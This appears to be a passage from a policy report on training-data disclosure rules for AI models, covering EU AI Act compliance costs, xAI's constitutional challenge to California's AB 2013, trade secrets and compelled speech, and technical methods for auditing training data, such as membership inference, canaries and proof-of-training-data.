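Companies sometimes count licence fees among the costs of documentation, but a company can describe its data without paying to license it. In a Brussels Signal article, the trade association CCIA Europe warned that start-ups could not afford long negotiations, but it was objecting to proposals on licensing and prior permission, which could cost far more than documentation.

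### Why the 2021 estimates don't fit models

The best-known figures come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act. It put the maximum cost at about €10,000 for a company that provides a high-risk system and already follows standard business procedures. Some companies would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

The Commission relied on Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2022), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, whose project was led by the Brussels think tank CEPS. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains their method:

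1. They estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of an AI system if the company met none of the requirements already.
2. They assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk.
3. They reduced the cost for companies that already did some of the work, such as testing for accuracy.

They also estimated the cost of a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. Setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and running it would cost another €71,400 a year. The Commission left this out. Its staff said that most AI companies already had such a system and that including it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). A company that makes medical scanners may already have one, but a start-up is much less likely to. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament,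 objected that start-ups would have to build these systems from scratch before they could sell anything. Voss later led Parliament's work on the copyright resolution, which would require far more documentation from model developers.

The Center for Data Innovation used the same research to predict that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS replied that the Center had apparently applied the 17% to all spending on AI. If only a tenth of that spending went on high-risk systems, the total would be about €3 billion, and lower still after accounting for what companies already did. The cost to a single firm could still be high. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's statistics office later estimated about $600,000 to get one high-risk system ready and $100,000 a year after that.

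These figures are of little use for estimating what documentation costs providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal placed no duties on these providers, so nobody had a reason to estimate the cost of such duties. Providers of first-tier models don't need a quality management system or a conformity assessment, which account for much of the compliance cost for high-risk AI. Applying the 17% figure to a €50 million training run gives €8.5 million, which is implausibly high for producing a few documents. In November 2025 the Commission's staff acknowledged that there were still "no reliable calculations" of what businesses were spending to comply with the Act.

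### An estimate for general-purpose models

The most detailed cost estimate for models is the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that supported binding rules. It covers Parliament's draft of June 2023, which the 150 executives opposed.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
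| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

For internal evaluation, The Future Society assumed that a developer would add five people for three months, at San Francisco salaries, and need a third more time for each tenfold increase in compute. The cost of outside evaluation included ten days of experts' time a month at $3,000 a day, €30,000 in fixed fees and the time of the developer's own staff. It also allowed for models failing the first evaluation, at assumed rates from 10% for the smallest models to 90% for the largest. Only about €30,000 of the last category was for writing documentation. The other €330,000 was for a quality management system, which the final Act doesn't require of model providers.

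The percentages seem too low because The Future Society divided compliance costs by the total investment needed to build a model. That total includes chips, which a developer can reuse, and about €41 million in wages regardless of the model's size. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model with 10^25 FLOP in the tens of millions of euros. If it is €50 million, compliance costs equal 2% of the training cost, compared with 0.42% of the total investment. A 20-person start-up that trained a model with 10^24 FLOP might pay €2 million in wages instead of €41 million, which would raise compliance costs from 1.34% to almost 4% of its total investment.

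The Future Society also left out some expensive parts of the final rules, including protecting a model's parameters from theft and reporting serious incidents. If the true total were five times its estimate, a company spending €50 million on a training run at 10^25 FLOP would pay about 10% more, and a company spending €500 million at 10^26 FLOP would pay 1.4% more.

### A frontier lab and a small open developer

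Suppose a small open-source developer trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, while a frontier lab uses 10^26 FLOP. If 10^25 FLOP costs €50 million and the price rises in proportion to compute, the small developer's run costs €1 million and the lab's costs €500 million.

Suppose each developer needs 80 hours of an engineer's time and 40 hours of a lawyer's to write its summary. These hours are a guess and assume that both developers kept good records. The Commission uses average EU labour costs of €32.70 an hour for technicians and €40.50 for professionals such as lawyers. For the lab, The Future Society's San Francisco salary figures come to about €221 an hour for a researcher and €104 for legal staff.

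| | Small open developer | Frontier lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | €1 million | €500 million |
| Public summary | €4,200 (0.4%) | €22,000 (0.004%) |
| Technical documentation | Exempt | €30,000 (0.006%) |
| Evaluating systemic risk | Not required | €1.05 million (0.2%) |

The critics are right that the summary is a heavier burden for the small developer, by a factor of about 100, but it still costs only €4,200. One person would have to spend nearly nine months on the form before it cost 5% of the training run.

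Developers could spend more on avoiding mistakes in the form than on filling it in. The maximum fine is at least €15 million, so even the smallest provider could in theory owe fifteen times what it spent on training. The AI Office is very unlikely to impose that on a small developer for an incomplete answer, but a cautious founder might still pay a law firm to check every line.

The small developer benefits far more from staying out of the second tier. Evaluating its model at The Future Society's lowest price would cost about €464,000, nearly half the cost of the training run. Mid-sized companies just above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore probably have the strongest complaint. They have the duties of a frontier lab but much less money. A company that released four such models a year could spend €2.5 million on evaluations, although the Code lets it do less for models that are no riskier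 than one it has already assessed.

### What the small developers' summaries show

Several small or publicly funded projects have published summaries of their training data, including Apertus in Switzerland, Bielik in Poland, the French start-up Pleias and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviews five early summaries and gives four passing grades. It argues that if small teams can publish summaries "without being overburdened", well-funded companies can too.

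This is good evidence that the form is manageable. Leading companies had far more money but still had not published their own forms when Blankvoort and colleagues wrote in March 2026, so the cost of the paperwork can hardly have been the reason.

The Apertus case is weaker evidence about small companies in general. The Apertus team had to document its sources anyway to release its data, and it had no user data or commercial licences to describe. A start-up that bought data from brokers and ran its own crawler would have more to check, and might worry about competitors or lawsuits. However, the template requires the least detail about private data of the kind brokers sell.

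A study of published summaries also misses any developers who found the rules too expensive and so kept their models out of the EU or never trained them. Blankvoort and colleagues showed that some small teams can cope with the rules, but finding out how many can't would require asking the developers who stayed away.

### Old records and relief for small firms

Reconstructing records can easily cost more than filling in the form. Larkfield, the hypothetical company from earlier, used 43 public text datasets. If an engineer spent half an hour recording each one when downloading it, the work would take about 22 hours and cost €700 at the Commission's rate for technicians. If nobody did this and someone later needed two days to trace each dataset, the tracing would take 688 hours and cost €22,500.

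The EU allows gaps in the summaries of older models based on the age of the model, not the data. If Larkfield trains a new model in 2027 on web pages it collected in 2021, it needs a full summary even if it kept poor records. The template still allows some gaps. For example, providers can write "not known" for the dates when someone else collected a public dataset.

The shorter domain list for small firms mainly lets them disclose less. It saves less work than it seems to, because they still have to rank all the domains they crawled, and software can then print a list of any length.

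The AI Omnibus did little about the cost of documenting models. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal, projected savings of €297 million to €433 million. The German AI Association mentions savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure is for the EU's wider package of digital reforms. Niestadt's breakdown of the annual savings shows where most of the AI money would come from:

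| Proposed change | Estimated saving a year |
| --- | --- |
| Ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| Delaying the rules for high-risk systems | €68 million to €204 million |
| Extending small firms' privileges to somewhat larger companies | €2.5 million |

None of these savings comes from the training-data summary. The estimates are also open to doubt because the Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates for the wider package simplistic and one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings.

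### Models delayed or withheld in the EU

Companies have delayed AI products in Europe, but the best-known cases concern other laws. In June 2024 Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms. The following month Meta said it would not release its next image-processing Llama models in the EU, citing an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Reports at the time linked the decision to privacy law and Meta's plans to train on Europeans' posts. When the models came out that September, European companies could use the text-only versions, but the licence barred them from using the ones that processed images.

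These decisions support the general claim that regulation can deprive Europeans of access to new AI. They don't show that the training-data summary has this effect, because the duty to publish it began only in August 2025. The summary is also unlikely to cause long delays, since no regulator has to approve it before a developer releases a model.

Google's chatbot Bard is the closest example of missing documents delaying a release. Google opened Bard to users in the US and Britain in March 2023 and planned to launch it in the EU that June. Ireland's data protection regulator objected that it had not seen Google's assessment of the privacy risks, and Google postponed the launch until July. Google might have avoided that postponement by preparing the assessment while it was building Bard.

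## Trade secrets and compelled speech

Larkfield might spend only a few thousand euros describing its training data, but it could lose far more if publishing the description helped a competitor build an equally good model. Some developers therefore object that their data recipes are trade secrets. In the US, Elon Musk's company xAI also argues that requiring it to publish such a description violates its right to free speech.

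### What a rival could learn

In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner tries to keep secret. EU law uses a very similar definition. A new combination of public information can qualify, so Larkfield could have a trade secret in its choice of web pages even though other people wrote all of them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects that xAI treats personal data and copyrighted works it got from others as its own proprietary information. This is a good objection if a developer claims the works themselves as a trade secret, but a weaker one if it claims only its selection of them.

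*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) explains what xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, feared competitors would learn from disclosures about its training data. Most developers can find court judgments on the courts' own websites, but a developer that also used a less obvious legal site, or assembled a private collection of lawyers' briefs, might build a better legal model. A competitor that learned of the extra source could get it too. The size of a dataset would show competitors where their own data fell short, and the cleaning methods would show what xAI thought made data useful.

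The proportions of each source in the training mix could be worth even more. Suppose Larkfield trained on five sources, each making up at least 5% of the mix. If the shares vary in steps of five percentage points, there are 3,876 possible mixes. Testing them all on small models at €1,000 each would cost €3.9 million, and the best mix for a small model might not be the best for a large one. A competitor that knew Larkfield's mix could skip most of that search.

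Current rules reveal little of this.

| What a rival would want | EU public summary | California's AB 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | Sources or owners, in a "high-level summary" |
| Crawled websites | Top 10% of domains for large companies | The same general duty |
| Licensed sources | Only whether licences exist, and for which kinds of data | The same general duty, plus whether the developer bought or licensed data |
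| Size | Three broad bands | General ranges |
| Proportions | No | No |
| Selection and cleaning | Mostly opt-outs and illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |

The EU's list of domains is probably the most useful item for a competitor, which could compare Larkfield's 200,000 domains with its own and crawl the ones it had missed. The other entries reveal much less. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that a company with a new filtering rule can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the rule. Companies can more easily claim secrecy for a specific rule like that than for a general description.

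### xAI's three claims

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It published a short, general disclosure as a precaution, but feared that the state would demand more. In January 2026 it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

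xAI's trade-secret claim relies on the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the clause can protect trade secrets. The company argued that AB 2013 takes its secrets outright, since a secret is worthless once it is public. Hattingh knows of no company that has won this argument about a trade secret.

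xAI also made the more usual argument that a regulation can go so far that it amounts to a taking. Courts then weigh the economic damage, the nature and purpose of the government's action, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the property. xAI said it had started investing in its data in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and complained that the law reaches back to models released since January 2022.

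In the Monsanto case, the Supreme Court protected pesticide data that the company had submitted while a federal law promised confidentiality, but not data it submitted after Congress changed that law. xAI's claim therefore looks stronger for Grok-1, which it first released in November 2023, than for Grok-4, which it released in July 2025, after the governor had signed AB 2013. Hattingh doubts that xAI could expect confidentiality even in 2023, because California already required disclosures about products such as cookware and pesticides, and a company entering a new industry could hardly assume that no rules would follow.

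A better precedent for xAI is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose each brand's ingredients. But the companies had to list the ingredients in order of quantity, which is much closer to disclosing a recipe than anything California clearly requires.

xAI's second claim was that California was violating the First Amendment by forcing it to convey a particular message. The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, and that can include silence about facts. xAI also argued that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence systems favoured some viewpoints over others. According to legislative documents, disclosure would help people identify and reduce bias, which xAI took as an attempt to influence Grok's output.

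xAI's last claim was that the law is too vague to follow. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI said it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages.

### Why the judge refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal rejected xAI's request on 4 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) dates the order to Thursday (5 March), but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) had reported it the day before, on Wednesday.

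On the takings claim, xAI had not shown that the law would affect any trade secrets, according to a summary in Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026). Bloomberg Law reported that Bernal also criticised the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. It is awkward to prove in public that a secret is valuable without revealing it, but xAI could have asked to show the judge specific examples under seal.

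The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning on the other claims at length. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. Commercial speech gets less protection than political speech. Someone might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained its model on certain medical data. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use such information, and saw nothing in the law's text meant to change what models output.

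The judge wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on its speech claim, because later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that California had demanded more than it needed. That was not enough for an injunction, which required xAI to show that it was likely to win.

On vagueness, Bernal noted that a precise list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI easily used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint. He left some questions for later, including whether the law covers only training data or everything a company used in development.

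The refusal therefore does not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional. It means only that California can enforce the law while the courts decide.

The vaguer the summaries California accepts, the easier it is for the state to argue that they reveal no secrets, but the harder it is to argue that they help consumers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published general disclosures. If the attorney general accepts those, xAI will have to explain why its own would be more damaging. But consumers learn very little from those disclosures, as the earlier comparison showed.

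### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. In May it argued that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had put forward, and that Bernal had speculated about what the state might prove later, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported.

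Outside groups supporting California had until 22 July to file friend-of-the-court briefs. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, filed one with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The brief compares the summaries to ingredient labels, and notes that xAI's lawyers had compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. CAIDP says that removing some kinds of data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of models for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell without disclosure whether a developer has done it. Even the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, took California's side. In its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute favours a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

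xAI answered in September that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors. The judges heard the case on 18 November, and one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November. The lower court has paused its own proceedings, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

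### Three tests for compelled speech

The outcome of a compelled-speech challenge depends largely on which of three tests the court applies. Two of the tests are named after Supreme Court cases about advertising.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show | Prospects for published risk assessments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech | The rule reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome | Good, if courts accept that the assessments are factual |
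| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Uncertain, especially if a confidential report would work as well |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other rules that compel particular content | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Poor, though preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest |

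Bernal applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* except to prevent misleading advertising. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that the Ninth Circuit has repeatedly applied *Zauderer* more widely, for instance in a 2019 case about a notice that Berkeley required mobile-phone shops to give customers.

A risk assessment is harder to defend as "purely factual" than a training-data summary. Larkfield can count its tokens, but it has to judge whether its model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, and experts disagree about both. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit objected to a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. The court accepted that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but not that its opinions on politically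 contentious categories were. By that reasoning, a state could more easily make Larkfield publish its existing safety framework than its opinion of how dangerous AI is.

The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in a climate case on 9 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. But the court found that requiring companies to report emissions from suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risks, probably violated the First Amendment. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) described the result as a partial victory for the business groups that had sued.

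This is a worrying precedent for California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Such a summary is more like a company's forecast of how climate change will affect its business, while a summary of training data resembles a count of the company's own emissions. The comparison isn't exact, because SB 53 concerns deaths and physical damage rather than mainly financial risk, and a court might find the state's interest in preventing them much stronger.

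Hattingh thought in January that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be safer from challenge than AB 2013 because of the harm they aim to prevent and because they exempt trade secrets. The exemption is a good answer to a takings claim, but it doesn't help much with a speech claim, since a company can object to publishing an opinion that contains no secrets.

Even a win for California could cause problems for other states. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a lawyer for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says he expects the courts to favour California, but that repeated requests for injunctions could make transparency laws start and stop unpredictably. If the Ninth Circuit upheld AB 2013 under *Central Hudson*, companies would have more grounds to challenge other laws than if it had applied *Zauderer*. Its ruling would not bind federal courts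 in New York or Illinois, though judges there could adopt the same reasoning. Sokhansanj warns that a narrow reading of *Zauderer* could also threaten disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law.

### The EU's split between public and confidential disclosure

EU lawmakers wrote a compromise on secrecy into the AI Act. Under Recital 107, the AI Office should consider "the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information" when it designs the public summary.

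The template therefore requires less detail about data that competitors would find harder to get, such as Larkfield's call-centre transcripts. This protects competition fairly well, but outsiders learn least about private data, which they have the fewest other ways to investigate.

The AI Office can ask for some of the missing detail in confidence, and a company cannot refuse just because the answer contains a trade secret. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive expressly allows laws that require companies, in the public interest, to disclose trade secrets to the public or authorities. A company could still argue that a particular demand was disproportionate.

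California's AB 2013 requires public disclosure and has no exemption for trade secrets, while SB 53 lets developers redact them. Redaction is simple, but the company first decides what to hide. SB 53 therefore requires it to describe the type of information it removed, justify the removal and keep the original for five years, so an official could later check whether it had been honest.

A confidential filing might have avoided much of the dispute over AB 2013. On appeal, xAI argued that its case differed from a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision that favoured Oregon's drug-price rules, partly because companies there report to an agency that normally withholds trade secrets. But confidential reports would not help the consumers whom California says it wants to help.

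The two systems also affect each other, because information stops being secret once a company publishes it anywhere. If Larkfield publishes a list of its crawled domains to meet EU requirements, it cannot plausibly tell a Californian judge that the list is a trade secret.

### Secrecy as protection from copyright suits

Authors and their lawyers suspect that developers are hiding their sources from copyright holders rather than from competitors. Developers have a financial reason to do so. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded books from pirate libraries. If Larkfield had used 200,000 pirated books, a settlement at the same rate would cost $600 million. Keeping the collection's name out of a public summary could be worth far more to Larkfield than any advantage over its competitors.

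A developer can keep training data secret both to protect a competitive advantage and to avoid being sued. An obscure collection of pirated textbooks, for example, might improve a model and also expose its developer to lawsuits. A court deciding whether something is a trade secret would look mainly at its value to competitors, so a company's fear of being sued neither creates a trade secret nor rules one out.

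A judge or regulator can still test the company's explanation, for example by asking what a competitor could do with each item of information. Other developers would gain nothing from learning that Larkfield's data include copyrighted books, because theirs almost certainly do too. They might gain a lot from knowing the proportions of each source, but that would be of little help to an author. If Larkfield resisted disclosing its use of books as strongly as it resisted disclosing the proportions, competition would be a poor explanation for its resistance.

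The age of the sources also helps show whether they are still commercially sensitive. The data mix for a 2022 model is of little use to a company building one in 2027, but writers whose books went into it may still want compensation. A developer that claims old sources are as sensitive as new ones should have to explain why.

Offering confidentiality may be the most revealing test of why a company objects to disclosing its training data. Courts in copyright cases use protective orders, which let the other side examine documents but forbid wider disclosure. xAI cites these orders as evidence that information about datasets is valuable, but they also show that a court can give authors' lawyers access without giving it to competing developers. A company worried only about competitors should be willing to accept strict terms of this kind. If it still refuses, it is probably worried about the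 authors, although it might also reasonably fear leaks.

Regulators could ask for a full list of sources in confidence and then decide which names to publish. The European Parliament's proposed presumption of use would go further by giving developers less to gain from withholding their sources.

Confidential disclosure works only if the company's account is complete. In a copyright case against it, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this number "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

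## Whether disclosures can be checked and whether they change behaviour

A judge can doubt a figure like Meta's nine magazine issues but have no way to correct it. Most readers of a training-data summary are in the same position, because they have only the developer's account and perhaps access to the finished model.

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that disclosure laws can fail at three points. A law may require information that is too vague for its purpose (the specification gap). It may also fail because nobody makes companies comply or checks what they write (the enforcement gap). Even an accurate statement may change nothing, because customers ignore it or have no better product to switch to (the impact gap). Some of the team work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so the criticism comes from supporters of disclosure.

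### Levels of disclosure

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what the developer hands over.

| Level | What the developer provides | What someone could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | A description of the data, such as its size, sources and cleaning | Learn whether the data include personal information at all |
| 1b | An account of how it got the data, including licences, vendors, consent and workers' pay | Avoid a company that underpays the people who label its data |
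| 2a | Answers about whether a particular item is in the data | Find out whether a model learned from her book |
| 2b | Samples, or some of the datasets | Judge the quality of the material |
| 2c | All the data | Measure how well the data represent a population |

According to Shen and colleagues, current laws mostly stop at level 1, and none requires level 2a. The travel writer looking for her book therefore gets a document that would not mention it in any case. Their claim about level 2a is slightly too strong, because the nurse's GDPR request to Larkfield is very close to a level 2a query. The EU template also happens to give outsiders some of level 2b, because it requires providers to name large public datasets, which anyone can download.

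More access would not achieve every aim. Someone who wants an unbiased model might ask for proof that the training data represent everyone fairly, but a developer can offset unrepresentative data by giving extra weight to under-represented groups during training, or undo the balance of a representative dataset later. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

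### The record of food labels

Campaigners often ask for "nutrition labels" for AI, but Shen and colleagues found American nutrition labels a discouraging precedent. In 1994 the FDA sampled foods at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

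Private lawsuits have not filled the gap. Shoppers cannot sue under the federal labelling laws, although some use state consumer law. Competitors can sue over deceptive claims, but the juice company POM Wonderful's case against Coca-Cola, which Shen and colleagues cite as a success, was only a partial one. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2014, and a jury sided with Coca-Cola two years later. During the same period, the Federal Trade Commission was pursuing POM over health claims POM had made.

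The agencies found it too much work to measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, even though the test is fairly cheap. Checking a claim about training data is much harder, and few government agencies employ people who could try.

### Testing the model for a particular text

The best-known technical check is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A model usually predicts text it has seen before slightly better than new text. A simple version of the test works like this:

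1. The tester runs a passage through the model and records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The tester compares the result with a baseline, such as another model's score on the same passage, because a cliché is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it.
3. If the model did better than the baseline by more than a set margin, the tester flags the passage as probable training data.

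Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities, so outsiders often have to use weaker versions that rely on the model's answers alone.

Even the full version hardly works on pre-training data. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that in rigorous experiments existing tests do no better than random guessing. Some earlier results looked better because researchers had compared old articles from the training data with newer ones from outside it, so a test could succeed by recognising the date. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that each text leaves a weaker signal as developers train larger models on more data with fewer passes through it. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) adds that texts inside and outside the training data overlap heavily. For example, the travel writer's description of Copenhagen harbour probably resembles thousands of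 others.

The tests are much better at detecting fine-tuning data, including the human preferences that developers use in post-training. This is useful because even a small post-training dataset can matter a lot, but the tester needs a copy of the suspected examples, and developers rarely publish them.

Suppose a publishers' association tests whether 10,000 works are in Larkfield's training data, and 500 of them are. The test correctly flags 10% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,500. That makes 50 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, so only about a third of the flags are correct.

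The works the test does not flag are even less informative. Of the association's 9,855 unflagged works, 450 (4.6%) are in the training data, barely below the 5% it would have expected before testing. Larkfield therefore could not honestly cite a clean result as evidence that it had left a book out.

The same test does much better if Larkfield used half the works. It then flags 500 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 91% of its flags are right. Membership inference is therefore most believable for collections that the developer has already admitted using, which people have the least need to test.

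### Testing a whole collection

A tester with many texts can combine the weak evidence each one gives about whether a model was trained on it. Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed such a test, called dataset inference, in 2024. It checks whether the model does better on the whole collection than on similar texts that cannot have been in its training data.

Suppose that including an article in the training data improves the model's score on it by 0.05 of the normal spread of scores between articles. Random variation would hide so small an effect in any one article. When a tester compares two groups of *n* articles, the uncertainty in the difference is about √(2/*n*) of that spread. For a newspaper with 10,000 articles in each group, the uncertainty is 0.014, so a difference of 0.05 is about three and a half times as large. Chance would produce such a difference only about once in 5,000 tests.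 The travel writer has 600 articles, so her uncertainty would be 0.058, which is larger than the effect.

The main difficulty is finding a comparison group that matches the published articles in subject, style and date but has never been online. A newspaper might have enough unpublished drafts, but drafts are usually rougher than finished articles, and that difference could look like evidence that the model was trained on the published ones.

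Another approach is to examine the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Developers build it from a sample of text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* proposes building other tokenizers for comparison, which takes little computation. A positive result shows what text went into the tokenizer, but the developer may have trained the model on different text.

Website owners can also prepare evidence by planting a "canary", a unique string that nobody would write by chance. The travel writer could draw one string at random from 1,000, put it on her pages and keep the other 999 secret. If Larkfield's model later predicts the published string more easily than all the others, the chance of that happening by luck is one in 1,000. Shen and colleagues think canaries could give indisputable evidence, unlike membership inference. However, Johnny Wei and colleagues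 found in 2024 that a model with 176 billion parameters had detectably learned random strings only if they appeared more than about 90 times in its data. She would have to put the string on at least that many pages and hope that Larkfield's cleaning software did not delete it. The canary also would not help with articles that Larkfield had already copied.

### Finding what a developer left out

All these tests start with a text that someone suspects was in the training data. They are therefore reasonably suited to checking whether a developer used the data it listed, but this is seldom disputed, because few companies would gain by claiming sources they did not use.

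Food companies are a partial exception. More products listed sesame after US law made it a labelled allergen, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the low risk of a penalty for over-reporting. Google's statement under California's AB 2013 is similar. It covers everything from advertising to YouTube and says that datasets "may include" copyrighted material, a claim nobody could prove false.

Omissions matter much more. Larkfield describes 43 public text datasets. To show that it had used a forty-fourth, a tester would have to guess which one, get a copy and run a test that may not work. A wrong guess would rule out only one possibility among millions. Shen and colleagues therefore consider it very difficult to verify that a list is complete without knowing what to look for.

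A suspicious result may also have an innocent explanation. If the model can recite a page of the travel writer's book, Larkfield may have copied only reviews that quoted it. Ken Liu, one of Shen's co-authors, has shown with other colleagues that a model can complete a text word for word by combining fragments, even when its training data contain none of the text's phrases. People who can inspect the data face the reverse problem, because a lawyer who searches for an exact sentence will miss a translation or a lightly edited copy.

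### Tying a model to its training records

The only technical way to check for omissions is to account for the whole training run. A developer could start with a cryptographic commitment. Before training, Larkfield would compute a short code, called a hash, from its entire dataset and send the hash to the AI Office. Changing a single comma in the data would change the hash, so the AI Office could detect it if Larkfield substituted a cleaner dataset after being sued. But the hash would not prove that Larkfield trained the model on that data and nothing else.

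Proof-of-training-data protocols, such as the one Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud described in 2023, are meant to supply that link. In their protocol, the developer fixes the order of the data in advance and keeps the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A verifier can then rerun parts of the training to see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data it should have just been trained on, because a model briefly overfits to recent data. In experiments with models far smaller than today's, the protocol caught every attack known from earlier research.

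If a frontier training run cost €500 million, repeating even 1% of it would cost about €5 million. Suppose a verifier divides the run into 1,000 segments and repeats ten chosen at random. If the developer put unlisted data in 100 segments, the verifier has a 65% chance of repeating at least one of them, but the chance falls to 1% if all the unlisted data is in one segment. The 6,000 bad answers used in the emergent misalignment experiments would easily fit in one segment. A verifier should probably repeat the small fine-tuning stages in full and only sample pre-training.

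Identical training runs can differ slightly because of how chips round numbers, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, and a dishonest developer can try to hide cheating within that margin. Shen and colleagues cite *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*, a study of an earlier type of protocol.

Stronger methods exist but remain impractical. A zero-knowledge proof would let Larkfield prove that every training step used the committed data, without revealing the data. One 2024 system took about 15 minutes to prove one step for an image model with 10 million parameters. If Larkfield's run had 1.2 million steps, proving them one after another at that speed would take 34 years, and Larkfield's model is thousands of times larger than the image model. Sealed areas on a chip can sign a statement of what code they ran and would be much faster, but Shen and colleagues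 still list large-scale training inside them as a research problem.

| Check | What the tester needs | How well it works now | Can it reveal an unlisted source? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership inference | The text, and preferably token probabilities | About as well as guessing for pre-training data, better for fine-tuning data | Only one the tester has guessed |
| Dataset-level test | Thousands of texts and a matching unseen group | Can work for large collections | Only one the tester has guessed |
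| Canary | A string planted before the crawl | Well, if it appears often and survives cleaning | Yes, for the owner's own pages |
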